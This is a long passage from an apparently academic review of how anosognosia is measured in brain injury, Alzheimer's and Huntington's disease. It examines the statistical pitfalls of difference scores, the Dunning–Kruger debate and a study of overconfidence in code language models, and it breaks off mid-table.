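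A third option is to ask patients afterwards to estimate how they did. This removes most of the guesswork about what the test will be like, but it measures something different, because patients no longer have to foresee a difficulty. They only have to notice how the test went and remember it for a few seconds. Tondelli and colleagues, for example, had their 27 patients rate themselves after the tests.

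Marcel and colleagues asked patients how many words they could produce in a minute and how many digits they could repeat in order, then had them do both verbal tasks and estimate their ability again. Before the tasks, patients with left-hemisphere damage overestimated themselves more than those with right-hemisphere damage. Afterwards, the left-hemisphere patients lowered their estimates significantly, while the right-hemisphere patients adjusted theirs less.

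If the study had collected only forecasts, the left-hemisphere patients would have looked less aware. But damage to the left hemisphere often impairs language, so they had probably lost more of the ability they were asked about. If two people both expect to repeat seven digits, but one repeats six and the other four, the second has overestimated by more even though their forecasts were identical. The later estimates are better evidence of whether patients can learn from an attempt, although those who overestimated most also had the most room to lower their estimates.

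### Noticing errors during the task

Patients' predictions and later estimates of their performance do not show whether they noticed errors during the task. A man with a head injury may put the coffee in the kettle, notice at once and correct himself, but an examiner who asks only about the finished cup will not find out. To measure this emergent awareness directly, researchers have to record errors as they occur.

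In *Awareness of errors in naturalistic action after traumatic brain injury*, Hart, Giovannetti and colleagues (1998) had people with brain injuries and healthy volunteers carry out everyday tasks, and looked for signs that they had noticed their mistakes. The people with brain injuries noticed and corrected a smaller proportion of their errors than the volunteers.

The proportion of errors a person notices is a better measure of awareness than the number. If a patient makes 20 errors and notices 10, while a volunteer makes four and notices three, the patient has noticed more errors but a smaller share of them (50% compared with 75%). The patient's errors may also have been harder to notice. A skipped step leaves nothing to see, whereas spilled milk is obvious, so a fair comparison would match the types of error.

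Even the proportion of errors noticed can mislead, because someone who says "oops" after every action will appear to notice all of them. Researchers therefore also need to know how often people report an error they have not made, much as they need forecasts for successes as well as failures. A patient may also notice a mistake but carry on without mentioning it. Researchers can ask participants to say a particular word whenever they think they have made a mistake, but this reminds them to look for errors, so they may be more alert in the laboratory than at home.

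### Unfamiliar tests and learning from the attempt

Cacciamani and colleagues regard unfamiliar tests as the main difficulty with performance-based methods. Few people have counted how many words beginning with S they can say in a minute. A patient who predicts 30 and manages 12 may have misjudged how hard the test is, even if they are right about their own decline. Healthy people make such mistakes too, so researchers can subtract the average error of healthy people from the patient's. This correction works only if illness doesn't change how people judge an unfamiliar test.

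Familiar tasks, such as those in the errand choice test of Cocchini and colleagues, are safer. They also have a drawback, since patients may have found ways to do them despite the paralysis, like the man who tied a knot with one hand. The examiner will see this when the patient attempts the task.

But attempting the task also teaches patients about it. If an examiner alternates predictions and attempts, only the first prediction is unaffected by this learning. By the tenth prediction, a patient with a good memory will have learned from nine results, while a patient with a poor memory may have learned from none. The patient with the poor memory will then look less aware, even if both began with the same knowledge of their abilities. To measure anticipatory awareness, the examiner should collect every prediction before the first attempt.

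Learning is also difficult to measure if researchers follow up only on the tasks that patients overrated, as Marcel and colleagues did. High ratings tend to come down when someone repeats the question, even if nothing has happened in the meantime. A better design would have patients rate all the tasks twice and attempt a random half of them between ratings. If the ratings fell by three points for the attempted tasks and by one point for the others, about two points would be due to the attempts. This would be an underestimate if some of what patients learn from one task carries over to the others, as it may.

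## What happens when performance is subtracted from self-rating

Subtracting a patient's test result from their self-rating makes performance part of the awareness score. Patients who do badly on the test therefore tend to look unaware, however much they know about their deficits.

*Neural Correlates of Anosognosia in Alzheimer's Disease and Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Tondelli, Barbarulo and colleagues, 2018) provides a good example, although its aim was to find out whether three ways of measuring anosognosia are linked to the same part of the brain. Of the 27 patients, all from a memory clinic in Modena, 12 had Alzheimer's disease and 15 had mild cognitive impairment, a lesser decline that often precedes it. For the clinician rating, an examiner interviewed each patient and caregiver separately and used the Clinical Insight Rating Scale. The examiner scored the patient's insight into the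 reason for the visit, the cognitive deficits, the trouble they cause in daily life and their progression, each from 0 (full insight) to 2 (none). For the informant comparison, patients and caregivers completed the AQ-D.

The patients then took five tests. Three tested memory (for a story, a list of words and a complicated drawing). The other two, the Stroop test and a set of short tasks called the Frontal Assessment Battery, tested attention and self-control. Patients rated their own performance on each test from 0 (very poor) to 4 (very good). The researchers used published norms to convert the actual result to the same scale and subtracted it from the rating, so +4 is the greatest possible overestimate and −4 the greatest possible underestimate.

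| Test | Average discrepancy, mild impairment | Average discrepancy, Alzheimer's | Correlation of discrepancy with performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story recall | −0.60 | 0.66 | −0.66 |
| Word-list recall | −0.20 | 0.80 | −0.62 |
| Drawing recall | −0.60 | 0.16 | −0.51 |
| Frontal Assessment Battery | 0.60 | 1.25 | −0.82 |
| Stroop test | −0.20 | 0.58 | 0.73 with errors, 0.10 with time |

On every test, patients who performed worse had higher discrepancies. The Stroop correlation is positive because it counts errors. Stroop time was barely related to the discrepancy, perhaps because the converted score mainly reflected errors. Tondelli and colleagues call all of these correlations significant, but with 27 patients a correlation of −0.51 has a p-value of about 0.006, which is above their own threshold of 0.003. The paper also gives a Stroop average of 1.11 for all the patients together, which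 cannot be right if the two groups averaged −0.20 and 0.58.

Brain scans gave limited support for a single mechanism. On all seven measures, patients with higher scores had more shrinkage in the right hippocampus, a region important for memory. Tondelli and colleagues suggest that memory loss stops patients from updating what they know about themselves. But the area common to all seven measures was only six voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan), and only the results for the AQ-D and the Frontal Assessment Battery remained statistically significant after correction for the number of places examined.

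### Performance is part of the score

If five patients score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a test and all rate themselves at 2, their discrepancies (self-rating minus score) are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. All the variation in the discrepancies comes from the test, so they correlate perfectly and negatively with performance.

Real ratings vary, but the problem remains. Call the self-rating S, the performance P and the discrepancy D, so that D = S − P. The covariance of D with P, which measures how far they vary together, is

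Cov(D, P) = Cov(S, P) − Var(P)

Now suppose that the ratings are unrelated to performance and that both have the same variance, v. The first term is zero, so the covariance is −v. Subtracting two unrelated scores adds their variances, so the variance of D is 2v. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations:

−v / (√(2v) × √v) = −1/√2 = −0.71

Patients who picked their ratings out of a hat would produce this correlation. If the ratings do contain information and correlate with performance at r, the result becomes −√((1 − r)/2). It changes again if the ratings are less spread out than the test scores, as they are when most people choose the middle of the scale:

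| Correlation of self-rating with performance | Correlation of discrepancy with performance, equal spread | The same, with ratings half as spread out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.71 | −0.89 |
| 0.3 | −0.59 | −0.87 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.87 |
| 0.8 | −0.32 | −0.89 |

In the last column, the patients' self-knowledge makes almost no difference. The correlation of −0.82 on the Frontal Assessment Battery could come from ratings that are uncorrelated with performance and have about 71% of the spread of the test scores, or from ratings that correlate with performance at 0.3 and have 61% of the spread. We therefore can't tell from this correlation how much the patients knew about their own performance.

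Anything else that goes with poor performance will also seem to go with unawareness. Tondelli and colleagues found that the AQ-D correlated at 0.61 with the clinician's rating but with only one of the five discrepancies, the one for the Frontal Assessment Battery (0.59). They suggest that patients judged this test, which has several parts, by their general view of themselves. A simpler explanation is that patients with high AQ-D scores did badly on it, with a correlation of −0.75. The standard formula for holding performance constant gives

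(0.588 − 0.748 × 0.815) / √((1 − 0.748²) × (1 − 0.815²)) = −0.06

Among patients who did equally well on the test, then, those who rated themselves more highly did not have higher AQ-D scores. This estimate is rough because there were so few patients.

The same doubt applies to the scan results. Patients with a smaller hippocampus probably remember less, which would raise their discrepancy scores even if they rated themselves the same as other patients. The analysis adjusted for age and a brief test of general cognition, but not for performance on the test that the patients were rating. Adjusting for that score would show whether the self-ratings themselves are related to the hippocampus. The AQ-D result doesn't depend on these tests, but the AQ-D score is also a difference, between the patient's rating and the caregiver's, so errors in the caregiver's rating affect it.

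### How reliable a difference is

Measurement error is a separate problem. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* gives the usual formula for the reliability of a difference between two equally variable scores:

reliability of D = (R₁ + R₂ − 2r) / (2 − 2r)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores, and r is the correlation between them. If both scores have a reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.6, the reliability of their difference is (1.6 − 1.2) / (2 − 1.2), or 0.5.

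For example, if each score has a standard deviation of 10, its variance is 100, and with a reliability of 0.8, 20 of that is error. If the two scores correlate at 0.6, the variance of their difference is 100 + 100 − 2 × 60, or 80. Subtraction removes most of what the scores have in common, but their errors are independent, so the error variances add up to 40, half of the total. *The reliability paradox* describes the same trade-off in laboratory tasks, where researchers subtract a baseline because they expect it to correlate with the other score. In this example, a patient's discrepancy of 12 points would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so it could be due to chance.

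Edwards (1994) argues that we should expect difference scores to have low reliability, because researchers usually measure both components with the same instrument and the components often ought to correlate. But some researchers think the criticism is overstated. Williams and Zimmerman, in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, argue that it rests on unrealistic assumptions about the values in the formula. If the two scores in the example correlated at 0.3, the reliability of the difference would be 0.71, and if they were uncorrelated it would be 0.8, the same as for either score alone.

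Both sides are right about the formula, but it creates a problem for awareness research. Self-ratings correlate most strongly with performance when people know themselves well. For a test and rating of given reliability, the difference between them is therefore least reliable in the groups with the most self-knowledge. In a group with no self-knowledge, the difference can be very reliable, but much of its reliable variation comes from performance.

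### Luck and the ends of the scale

Performance on one day depends partly on luck, such as which questions came up. Suppose that test scores average 50 out of 100 and that luck accounts for half of the variation between people. A woman scores 30. On average, people with that score have an ability of 40 and lost ten points to bad luck. If she knows her ability exactly and expects 40, her discrepancy is +10. A man who scores 70 probably has an ability of 60 and was lucky, so if he also knows his ability exactly, his discrepancy is −10. If they took the test again, we would expect them to score about 40 and 60, which are closer to the average, an effect called regression to the mean.

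*Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence* (Feld, Sauermann and De Grip, 2017) treats performance as skill plus luck, and the expected score as skill plus overconfidence. The discrepancy, expected score minus performance, is then overconfidence minus luck. Bad luck lowers performance and raises the discrepancy by the same amount, so an unlucky person looks both less able and less aware. If luck accounts for half the variance in performance and overconfidence is unrelated to skill, the discrepancy still falls by half a point, on average, for each extra point of performance. Asking people to estimate their score after the test, as Tondelli and colleagues did, helps a little, because they can allow for any luck they noticed.

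The ends of the scale have a similar effect. If people's estimates are wrong by 20 points, too high or too low equally often, someone who scores 50 will say 30 or 70, and the errors cancel out. Someone who scores 95 will say 75 or, because 115 is impossible, 100, which is an average underestimate of 7.5 points. Someone who scores 5 will say 0 or 25, an average overestimate of 7.5. On a five-point scale from 0 to 4, a patient whose performance rates 0 cannot underestimate it, and would average a discrepancy of +2 by choosing ratings at random. A patient who performed at 4 would average −2.

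### Are the unskilled unaware?

Psychologists have argued about this subtraction in healthy people for more than twenty years. In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested students at Cornell University on humour, logical reasoning and grammar, asked them how well they had done, and divided them into quarters by their actual scores. Students in the bottom quarter greatly overestimated themselves, while those in the top quarter were more accurate. Kruger and Dunning explained this pattern, now called the Dunning–Kruger effect, by arguing that people need the same skills to recognise a bad answer as to avoid giving one. If they are right, incompetence itself makes people less aware of their deficits, even without brain damage.

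Krueger and Mueller replied in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002) that the pattern can arise just because estimates regress towards the average and most people think they are better than average. Suppose people place themselves at the 65th percentile on average, and their guesses rise by only two points for every ten points of real standing. The bottom quarter, whose real average is 12.5, will guess 57.5, which is 45 points too high. The top quarter, whose real average is 87.5, will guess 72.5, which is 15 points too low. Everyone follows the same rule, so nobody is a worse judge than anyone else. If the average guess were 50, both errors would be 30 points. In Krueger and Mueller's own data, the asymmetry also disappeared when they removed either regression or the better-than-average effect.

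Ackerman and colleagues made the same point with simulated data, in work quoted in Replication Index's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained*. They generated 500 pairs of random numbers, one for knowledge and one for self-rated knowledge, with a correlation of 0.19. In the bottom quarter by knowledge, knowledge averaged −1.22 and self-rated knowledge −0.21. In the top quarter, the averages were 1.36 and 0.27. In *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, published in The Psychologist, McIntosh and Della Sala use the term "double dipping" for using one test score both to rank people and to judge their estimates.

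Kruger and Dunning answered Krueger and Mueller by correcting for the test's unreliability, and most of the effect remained. Replication Index objects that this addresses the lesser of two problems. Luck makes a test score a poor guide to ability, but the score is still an exact record of what the student got, and students who cannot guess it exactly will produce the pattern even on a perfectly reliable test. Feld and colleagues also criticise a later version of the correction, which divides the slope by the test's reliability. The same score is still on both sides of the calculation, so dividing by a number below one enlarges the error.

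Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, attribute the pattern to the limits of the scale. They asked 665 economics students in Moscow, halfway through a statistics exam, to predict their total mark out of 100, with a bonus point for being within three marks. A model with random errors and limits at 0 and 100 fitted the average predictions almost perfectly, and they conclude that the effect is a statistical artefact. The close fit is less convincing than it looks, because they got it by setting the typical error at about 30 marks. The students' actual errors had a standard deviation of only 13, and the method that fits individual predictions also gave about 13. With errors of that size, the prediction of a student with the average mark of 40 would almost never reach either limit, so the limits can explain the pattern only among very weak and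 very strong students.

Gignac and Zajenkowski tested whether low scorers are worse judges of their own intelligence after allowing for regression to the mean. They fitted a line predicting self-rated intelligence from tested intelligence in 929 people. If low scorers judge themselves less well, their ratings should scatter more widely around the line, or the line should bend. Neither happened, and the correlation between test score and a rating's distance from the line was −0.05.

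Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, objects to how the two researchers converted self-ratings into IQs. People had ticked one of 25 boxes, which were converted to IQs from 40 to 160 in steps of five. Someone who ticked box 20 therefore got a self-rated IQ of 135, higher than 99% of people, but probably meant only that they were ahead of about 80%, which is an IQ of about 112. The conversion exaggerates errors among high scorers and could hide a real difference. The objection was fair, but *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023) reports a reanalysis with Hiller's conversion that again found no evidence for the effect. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* reaches a similar conclusion about creativity.

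Some researchers still reject a purely statistical explanation. *Blocked Presentation Leads Participants to Overutilize Domain Familiarity as a Cue* describes the statistical accounts as repeatedly debunked, at least as complete explanations. In *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, Dunning (2022) cites evidence that does not involve subtraction. Of 95 medical students learning to resuscitate patients, 36 failed, and only three of the 36 realised it before they saw a video of themselves. This does not show that those who failed were worse at judging themselves, because only someone who fails can wrongly believe they have passed. If nearly all 95 thought they had passed, those who failed were no worse at judging than the rest. Dunning's better evidence comes from two studies by Jansen and colleagues, each with more than 3,500 people. In the model that best explained the errors,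 poor performers were also worse at telling whether an answer was right.

Dunning also argues, surely correctly, that the misjudgements are real whatever causes them. Medical students who got a D+ or less in one exam had expected a B− on average, and a hospital has reason to worry about that. But a large overestimate is evidence of poor judgement only if it is larger than regression to the mean and general optimism would produce. The evidence is divided on whether such overestimates are that large. Likewise, a high discrepancy among the most impaired patients doesn't by itself show that severe impairment destroys awareness.

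The pattern also depends on how much people's performance varies. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews experiments in which people solved logic problems with a language model's help. They overestimated their scores by about four points, but low scorers no longer did so more than high scorers. Koch suggests that the help evened out the quality of people's work. If so, subtraction alone could account for part of the change. When ratings are unrelated to performance and vary equally, overestimation correlates with performance at −0.71, and halving the spread of performance weakens this correlation to −0.45.

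### Ways to avoid the subtraction

One alternative is to keep the two scores apart. Edwards recommends judging a difference score against a regression that uses both components. In polynomial regression, the researcher predicts some outcome, such as the volume of the hippocampus or the number of falls at home, from the self-rating, the performance, their squares and their product:

outcome = b₀ + b₁S + b₂P + b₃S² + b₄SP + b₅P²

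A difference score assumes that b₁ and b₂ are equal and opposite and that the last three terms are zero. Fitting the full equation lets researchers test these assumptions. If the outcome depends only on performance, the self-rating coefficient, b₁, will be close to zero, whereas a difference score would still correlate with the outcome. The squared terms can show whether the size of the gap between the two scores matters, whichever is higher.

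However, the method needs an outcome and many more patients. A sample of 27 people would be far too small to estimate five slopes. The method also doesn't give clinicians a score for an individual patient, and measurement error in either component still distorts the slopes.

Splitting the test is simpler. The researcher uses the odd-numbered questions to rank people by ability and the even-numbered ones to work out how far they overestimated, so luck on one half doesn't affect both sides of the comparison. But half a test is less reliable than a whole one: if the full test has a reliability of 0.8, each half has about 0.67, and a true slope of −0.3 between skill and overconfidence will appear as −0.2. Krueger and Mueller used two test scores in this way. Feld and colleagues think the method may have hidden a real effect, because the two scores correlated at only 0.17 on the difficult test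 and 0.56 on the easy one. Splitting also doesn't remove luck that affects both halves, such as a bad night's sleep.

Feld and colleagues correct for this shrinkage with a second measure of skill. They asked economics students in Maastricht to predict an exam grade, from 0 to 10, four weeks ahead, and used the students' average first-year grade as the second measure. They divided the covariance of overestimation with the first-year average by the covariance of the exam grade with the first-year average. Luck on the exam should be unrelated to grades from at least eight months earlier, so it drops out of both covariances. In the 67 students with complete data, the ordinary slope of overestimation on the exam grade was −0.77 and the corrected slope was −0.60.

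Luck therefore accounted for part of the effect but not most of it. Correcting for luck requires a second performance in which luck is independent of luck in the first, which is hard to obtain from patients who are getting worse. The correction also cannot explain the remaining slope. A slope of −0.60 means expectations rose by only 0.4 of a grade for each grade of skill. Weak students may be poor judges, or all students may cautiously predict something close to a typical grade.

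Scoring item-by-item forecasts with AUROC avoids much of this trouble, because it involves no subtraction, but the forecasts take longer to collect.

### Code models and 37 programming languages

AI researchers use the same subtraction. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six language models, including GPT-4o and the much smaller Mistral 7B, on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages, with 1,000 questions for most languages and 90 for the rarest, Ceylon. The paper reports that the models were most overconfident in rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog, where they did badly, and that weaker models were more overconfident than stronger ones.

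The researchers measured confidence in two ways. For absolute confidence, the model gave a number between 0 and 1 along with its answer, and the researchers averaged these numbers for each language. For relative confidence, the model saw two questions and chose the one it was more confident of answering. The researchers used a rating system like the one for chess players to turn these choices into a score for each question, then rescaled the scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1.

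The paper defines overconfidence as perceived minus actual performance. On that definition, the Dunning–Kruger effect should appear as a negative correlation between overconfidence and performance. But the main tables correlate performance with absolute minus relative confidence, a quantity that does not include actual performance at all, and the correlation is positive, at 0.775. An invented example shows how this can happen:

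| | Python | COBOL |
|---|---|---|
| Actual performance | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Absolute confidence | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Relative confidence | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Overconfidence as defined (absolute confidence − performance) | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Quantity in the tables (absolute − relative confidence) | 0.45 | 0.30 |

This model is more overconfident in COBOL by the definition, but the quantity in the tables is higher for Python. Relative confidence is the same for both languages here because of the rescaling. If a model compares only questions about the same language, it will be more confident about some than others however hard the language is, and its average relative confidence will probably be near 0.5. The paper does not specify whether the pairs came from the same language. If they did, the positive correlation mostly means that the models' absolute confidence was higher where they performed better,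 which is some evidence of self-knowledge rather than a lack of it. The rescaling could also explain why strong models look underconfident on the relative measure, since an average near 0.5 is below any high level of performance.

The paper's discussion of the table concludes that overestimation is higher for the better models and languages, the opposite of its main claim. The correlation rises to 0.921 for models with extra training on a single language. The researchers interpret this as a stronger Dunning–Kruger effect, but it may only mean that the training made confidence match performance more closely.

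The figures also need checking, because at least some of the table's entries are probably copying errors. The table gives the same correlations and p-values for the 37 languages as for the six models. A correlation of 0.775 across 37 languages fits the reported p-value of about 0.00000002, but across six models the p-value would be about 0.07. The same three correlations also appear for untrained models, in a comparison that covers only eight languages.

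The graphs are better evidence, because they plot confidence and performance separately, and the gap between them is wider for the harder languages. But subtraction would produce this pattern for any model whose confidence rises less steeply than its performance. A model that was 85% confident in every language would be 45 points overconfident where it got 40% right and 10 points underconfident where it got 95% right. Moore and Healy describe the same pattern in people, who overestimate their performance on difficult tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. Unlike in studies of patients, luck is a minor factor here, because with 1,000 questions the standard error of a model's score is at most 1.6 percentage points. Adding questions would therefore not remove the pattern. The researchers leave open whether the effect is purely statistical.

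Calculating the AUROC of absolute confidence separately for each language could reveal more from the same data. If it were as high for COBOL as for Python, the models would be overconfident about COBOL in general, but their confidence would distinguish right answers from wrong ones equally well in both languages. A lower AUROC for COBOL would be much better evidence that the models lack insight where they lack skill.

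## Different measures applied to the same patients

If anosognosia is a single condition, clinicians' ratings, relatives' reports and tests should mostly identify the same patients as unaware. Few researchers have used all three methods on the same patients, and their results do not agree well.

### Thirty people in Leiden

Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disease that causes involuntary movements, mental decline and changes in behaviour. Some patients do not notice movements that are obvious to others. In *Anosognosia and avoidant coping do not impact work in early Huntington's disease*, van der Zwaan, Roos and de Bot (2025) studied 117 carriers of the gene, 33 with definite movement symptoms and 84 without. All had worked within the previous two years.

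A physician and a neuropsychologist each judged whether the participant clearly lacked awareness of their symptoms, and answered no if in doubt. Participants and their partners or close relatives also filled in a questionnaire on apathy, disinhibition and trouble with planning. The researchers compared the two sets of answers, and also compared the participants' answers about planning with their results on cognitive tests. In both comparisons, a person counted as unaware if their discrepancy was at least 1.96 standard deviations from the average.

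| Criterion | People identified as unaware |
|---|---|
| Physician | 13 |
| Neuropsychologist | 17 |
| Either clinician | 24 |
| Comparison with relative | 5 |
| Comparison with tests | 6 |
| Any of these | 30 |

The three methods classified 24, 5 and 6 people as unaware, a total of 35 classifications for 30 people. At least 25 of the 30 were therefore classified as unaware by only one method.

Even the clinicians often disagreed with each other. Both thought that 79 people were aware. Some people had only one rating, but if we assume that both clinicians had rated everyone whom either called unaware, there were 103 complete pairs:

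| | Neuropsychologist: unaware | Neuropsychologist: aware |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician: unaware** | 6 | 7 |
| **Physician: aware** | 11 | 79 |

They agreed on 85 of the 103 people (83%), but two clinicians who seldom diagnose unawareness will agree on most people by chance. If they had picked their 13 and 17 cases at random, we would expect them to agree on about two unaware people (13 × 17 / 103) and 75 aware ones (90 × 86 / 103), or 77.3 in total before rounding. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

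(85 − 77.3) / (103 − 77.3) = 0.30

If some of the 18 disputed cases had only one rating, kappa could be as high as 0.39, which is still poor for two professionals answering the same yes/no question. Van der Zwaan and colleagues argue that variability between raters was small because each clinician found a similar balance of aware and unaware people. That shows the clinicians diagnosed unawareness about equally often, but not that they would have diagnosed it in the same people.

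The study's main figure, that a quarter of the participants had or may have had anosognosia, counts everyone who met any criterion, so false positives add up. If each of the two clinicians and two comparisons wrongly identified 5% of aware people, and their errors were independent, 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%, of a fully aware group would meet at least one criterion. Among the carriers without definite movement symptoms, 18% did. The real error rates are unknown, but the 18% is weak evidence that anosognosia begins before definite movement symptoms. The 45% among those with movement symptoms is harder to explain by false positives.

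### Agreement between clinicians and informants

Studies of Alzheimer's disease have found more agreement, though not between all the methods. In 2007, Hannesdottir and Morris used all three on 92 patients. According to Tondelli and colleagues' summary, the clinicians' ratings correlated with the discrepancies between patients' and informants' ratings, but neither correlated with the discrepancies between patients' self-ratings and their performance. These last discrepancies were related to scores on tests of memory and executive function (planning, self-control and similar abilities).

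Leicht, Berwig and Gertz found much the same in a 2010 study of 32 patients, which forms part of Leicht's 2011 doctoral thesis on impaired insight, *Fehlende Krankheitseinsicht bei Alzheimer-Demenz und methodische Aspekte ihrer Erfassung*. They used the Clinical Insight Rating scale, questionnaires for patients and caregivers, and four tests. After each test, patients estimated which fifth they fell into compared with people of the same age and education. The clinician's rating correlated strongly with the questionnaire discrepancy for everyday activities and moderately with the one for recent memory. None of these three scores correlated significantly with the discrepancy on a word-list learning test.

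Clinicians' ratings and questionnaire scores may agree in good part because both draw on the caregivers. The clinician interviewed both patient and caregiver before giving a rating, and the caregiver also filled in the questionnaires. In Leicht's sample, patients' and caregivers' answers were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.05 for recent memory and 0.06 for everyday activities. When two unrelated ratings vary equally, their difference correlates at 0.71 with either of them. A clinician who believed the caregivers would therefore have agreed quite well with the questionnaires, regardless of how aware the patients were of their deficits.

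The same problem affects one of the best results for agreement. *The Structured Interview for Insight and Judgment in Dementia* (Parrao, Brockman and colleagues, 2017) introduced an interview, the SIJID, and tried it on 124 patients with Alzheimer's disease in Western Australia. The examiner spends about 21 minutes with the patient and 16 with an informant, asking about symptoms, everyday abilities and dangerous behaviour. The total score correlated at 0.71 with the AQ-D.

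The SIJID is an interview and the AQ-D is a questionnaire, but both are scored by subtracting the patient's answers from the informant's, except for two SIJID items that the examiner rates. The correlation therefore shows that families answer similar questions similarly in both formats. This is good evidence that the SIJID works as an informant comparison, but it does not show that an informant comparison agrees with an independent method.

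The SIJID has unusually thorough reliability figures. When the same examiner repeated the interview with 18 patients after an average of ten days, agreement on its three parts ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. Agreement between two raters of 21 patients ranged from 0.86 to 0.96, but the second rater scored the answers that the first had just obtained, so these figures do not include differences in how examiners ask the questions. Parrao and colleagues also followed the patients for a year. Those who scored higher for dangerous behaviour on the SIJID at the start were more often admitted to hospital or residential care. This is useful evidence because an admission does not depend on the informant's opinion alone, as another questionnaire would.

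*Evaluation of anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease* (2012) compares the AQ-D with the Experimenter Rating Scale, a four-point scale on which a clinician grades how fully patients report their memory difficulties. The kappa between the two measures was 0.7, more than twice that between the two clinicians in Leiden. The AQ-D classified more patients as unaware, 17% compared with 14% in mild disease and 56% compared with 44% in moderate disease. The measures disagreed more often on patients who functioned less well in everyday life. Clinicians and informants can therefore agree reasonably well, at least in Alzheimer's disease. It is harder to explain why performance comparisons so often give different results.

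### How much disagreement measurement error can explain

Two noisy scores correlate less than the things they measure. With R₁ and R₂ as the reliabilities of the two scores, the expected correlation is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

Suppose a performance discrepancy has a reliability of 0.5 and a clinician's rating has a reliability of 0.8. Even if both measured the same thing, we would expect them to correlate at no more than √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.63. If the true correlation were 0.8, we would expect to observe about 0.51.

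Measurement error could explain much of the disagreement in Leiden. If two clinicians who answer the same question agree at only 0.3, a relative's questionnaire is unlikely to agree well with either of them. But error normally weakens a strong correlation without removing it. If the clinician's rating has a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.2 only if the reliability of the performance discrepancy were below 0.1.

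A discrepancy on a single test may come close to that. In Leicht's study, each discrepancy was the difference between two grades from 1 to 5, and on the word list the patients' discrepancies ran only from 0 to 3. The sample was also small. With 32 patients, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant, so the study would have missed a true correlation of 0.3 about six times out of ten. The finding of no association in Hannesdottir and Morris's 92 patients is stronger evidence, because a correlation of about 0.2 would have been significant in a sample that size.

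Tondelli and colleagues' figures suggest that much of the problem comes from relying on single tests. Their five test discrepancies correlated with one another at only 0.24 on average, so any one of them is a poor measure of whatever they have in common. The correlations in their paper imply that, if the five were standardised and added together, the sum would correlate at about 0.48 with the clinician's rating and 0.58 with the AQ-D. Those two correlated with each other at 0.61, so by this estimate the performance method agrees with them almost as well as they agree with each other. The estimate is rough because there were only 27 patients. The sum also partly reflects poor performance on the five tests, so some of the agreement may be due to how ill the patients were.

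### Cut-offs that leave little room for overlap

Methods can also disagree because one has a much stricter cut-off than another. If discrepancies follow a bell curve, the Leiden rule will classify only about 2.5% of people as overrating themselves, or about three people in a group of 117, no matter how many are actually unaware.

Even if the clinicians in Leiden had identified all five of the people whom the comparison with relatives identified, they would still have named 19 others, so kappa could be at most 0.29. For the comparison with tests, which identified six people, the highest possible kappa is 0.35. The study's design therefore ruled out good agreement in advance.

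Missing answers may have reduced the overlap further. The study counts 112 people as not unaware based on a comparison of their ratings with their relatives'. But for the 84 carriers without definite movement symptoms, the test statistics reported for this comparison fit only about 26 complete pairs of ratings. If so, most of these carriers could not have been counted as unaware by this measure, because they had no relative's ratings.

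Cut-offs cannot explain all of the disagreement. The physicians and neuropsychologists used the same rule and diagnosed unawareness at similar rates, so their kappa could have been as high as 0.84. Hannesdottir and Morris also compared whole ranges of scores, as did Leicht. Moving a cut-off changes how many patients count as unaware but not the correlation between the scores.

### Awareness of different things

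The methods in Leiden also assessed different problems. The clinicians considered any evident symptom and its effect on daily life, the relatives' questionnaire covered behaviour, and the tests measured mental speed, attention and similar abilities. If someone didn't notice their involuntary movements but knew they had become apathetic, a clinician could correctly rate them as unaware while their questionnaire score correctly indicated awareness.

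This could help to explain why the people whom the study classed as unaware reported more behavioural problems than the others did, with an average score of 103 compared with 75. Their relatives gave them an average of 94, so on average they were not playing down these problems. Van der Zwaan and colleagues suggest that people may be aware of some symptoms and not others. The rule of 1.96 standard deviations may also have included some people who rated themselves much worse than their relatives or test results did. The paper defines unawareness as rating oneself too well, but its counts of five and six people are closer to the six expected at both ends of a bell curve combined than to the three expected at one end.

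Leicht's study was designed to make the comparison fairer. Its clinician's rating and questionnaires both covered memory and everyday activities, and its performance measure was also a memory test. The performance discrepancy still did not correlate with the other measures. But even a memory questionnaire and a memory test require different judgements. A man may know that he forgets appointments but not whether seven words out of ten is a good score at his age. Leicht's healthy volunteers were not very good at estimating their scores either. Their estimates correlated with their results at 0.49 at best, on a test of verbal fluency, and not significantly on the word list.

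It is harder to tell whether patients really are more aware of one deficit than of another, because mild deficits cannot produce large discrepancies, as on the VATA-M. Leicht found the largest discrepancies for recent memory, everyday activities and apathy, all of which caregivers also rated as serious problems. Leicht concludes that insight is probably impaired for all deficits and that the discrepancies vary mainly because the deficits differ in severity.

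The results for attention do not fit this conclusion. Caregivers rated patients' attention about as badly as their everyday activities and apathy, with no significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons, yet the discrepancy for attention was significantly smaller than for either of the others. Because caregivers rated the deficits as similarly severe, this suggests that the patients were more aware of their problems with attention than of the other two. Rankin and Röhr, in *Insight into impaired social functioning in dementia*, likewise found that insight differed between aspects of social life, such as communication and sensitivity to others, but those differences also need to be checked against the size of each deficit.

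### Primary and secondary anosognosia

Hannesdottir and Morris proposed a more ambitious explanation, that the methods detect different impairments. Morris had helped develop the Cognitive Awareness Model, an account of how people keep track of their abilities. Suppose a woman who believes she is good with names forgets her neighbour's name. According to the model, she first stores the event in memory. A comparison mechanism then checks the event against her belief and updates the belief if the two don't match. Both the comparison and the stored belief feed into a further system that makes her conscious of how good her memory is.

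The process can fail in three places:

| Form of anosognosia | What fails |
|---|---|
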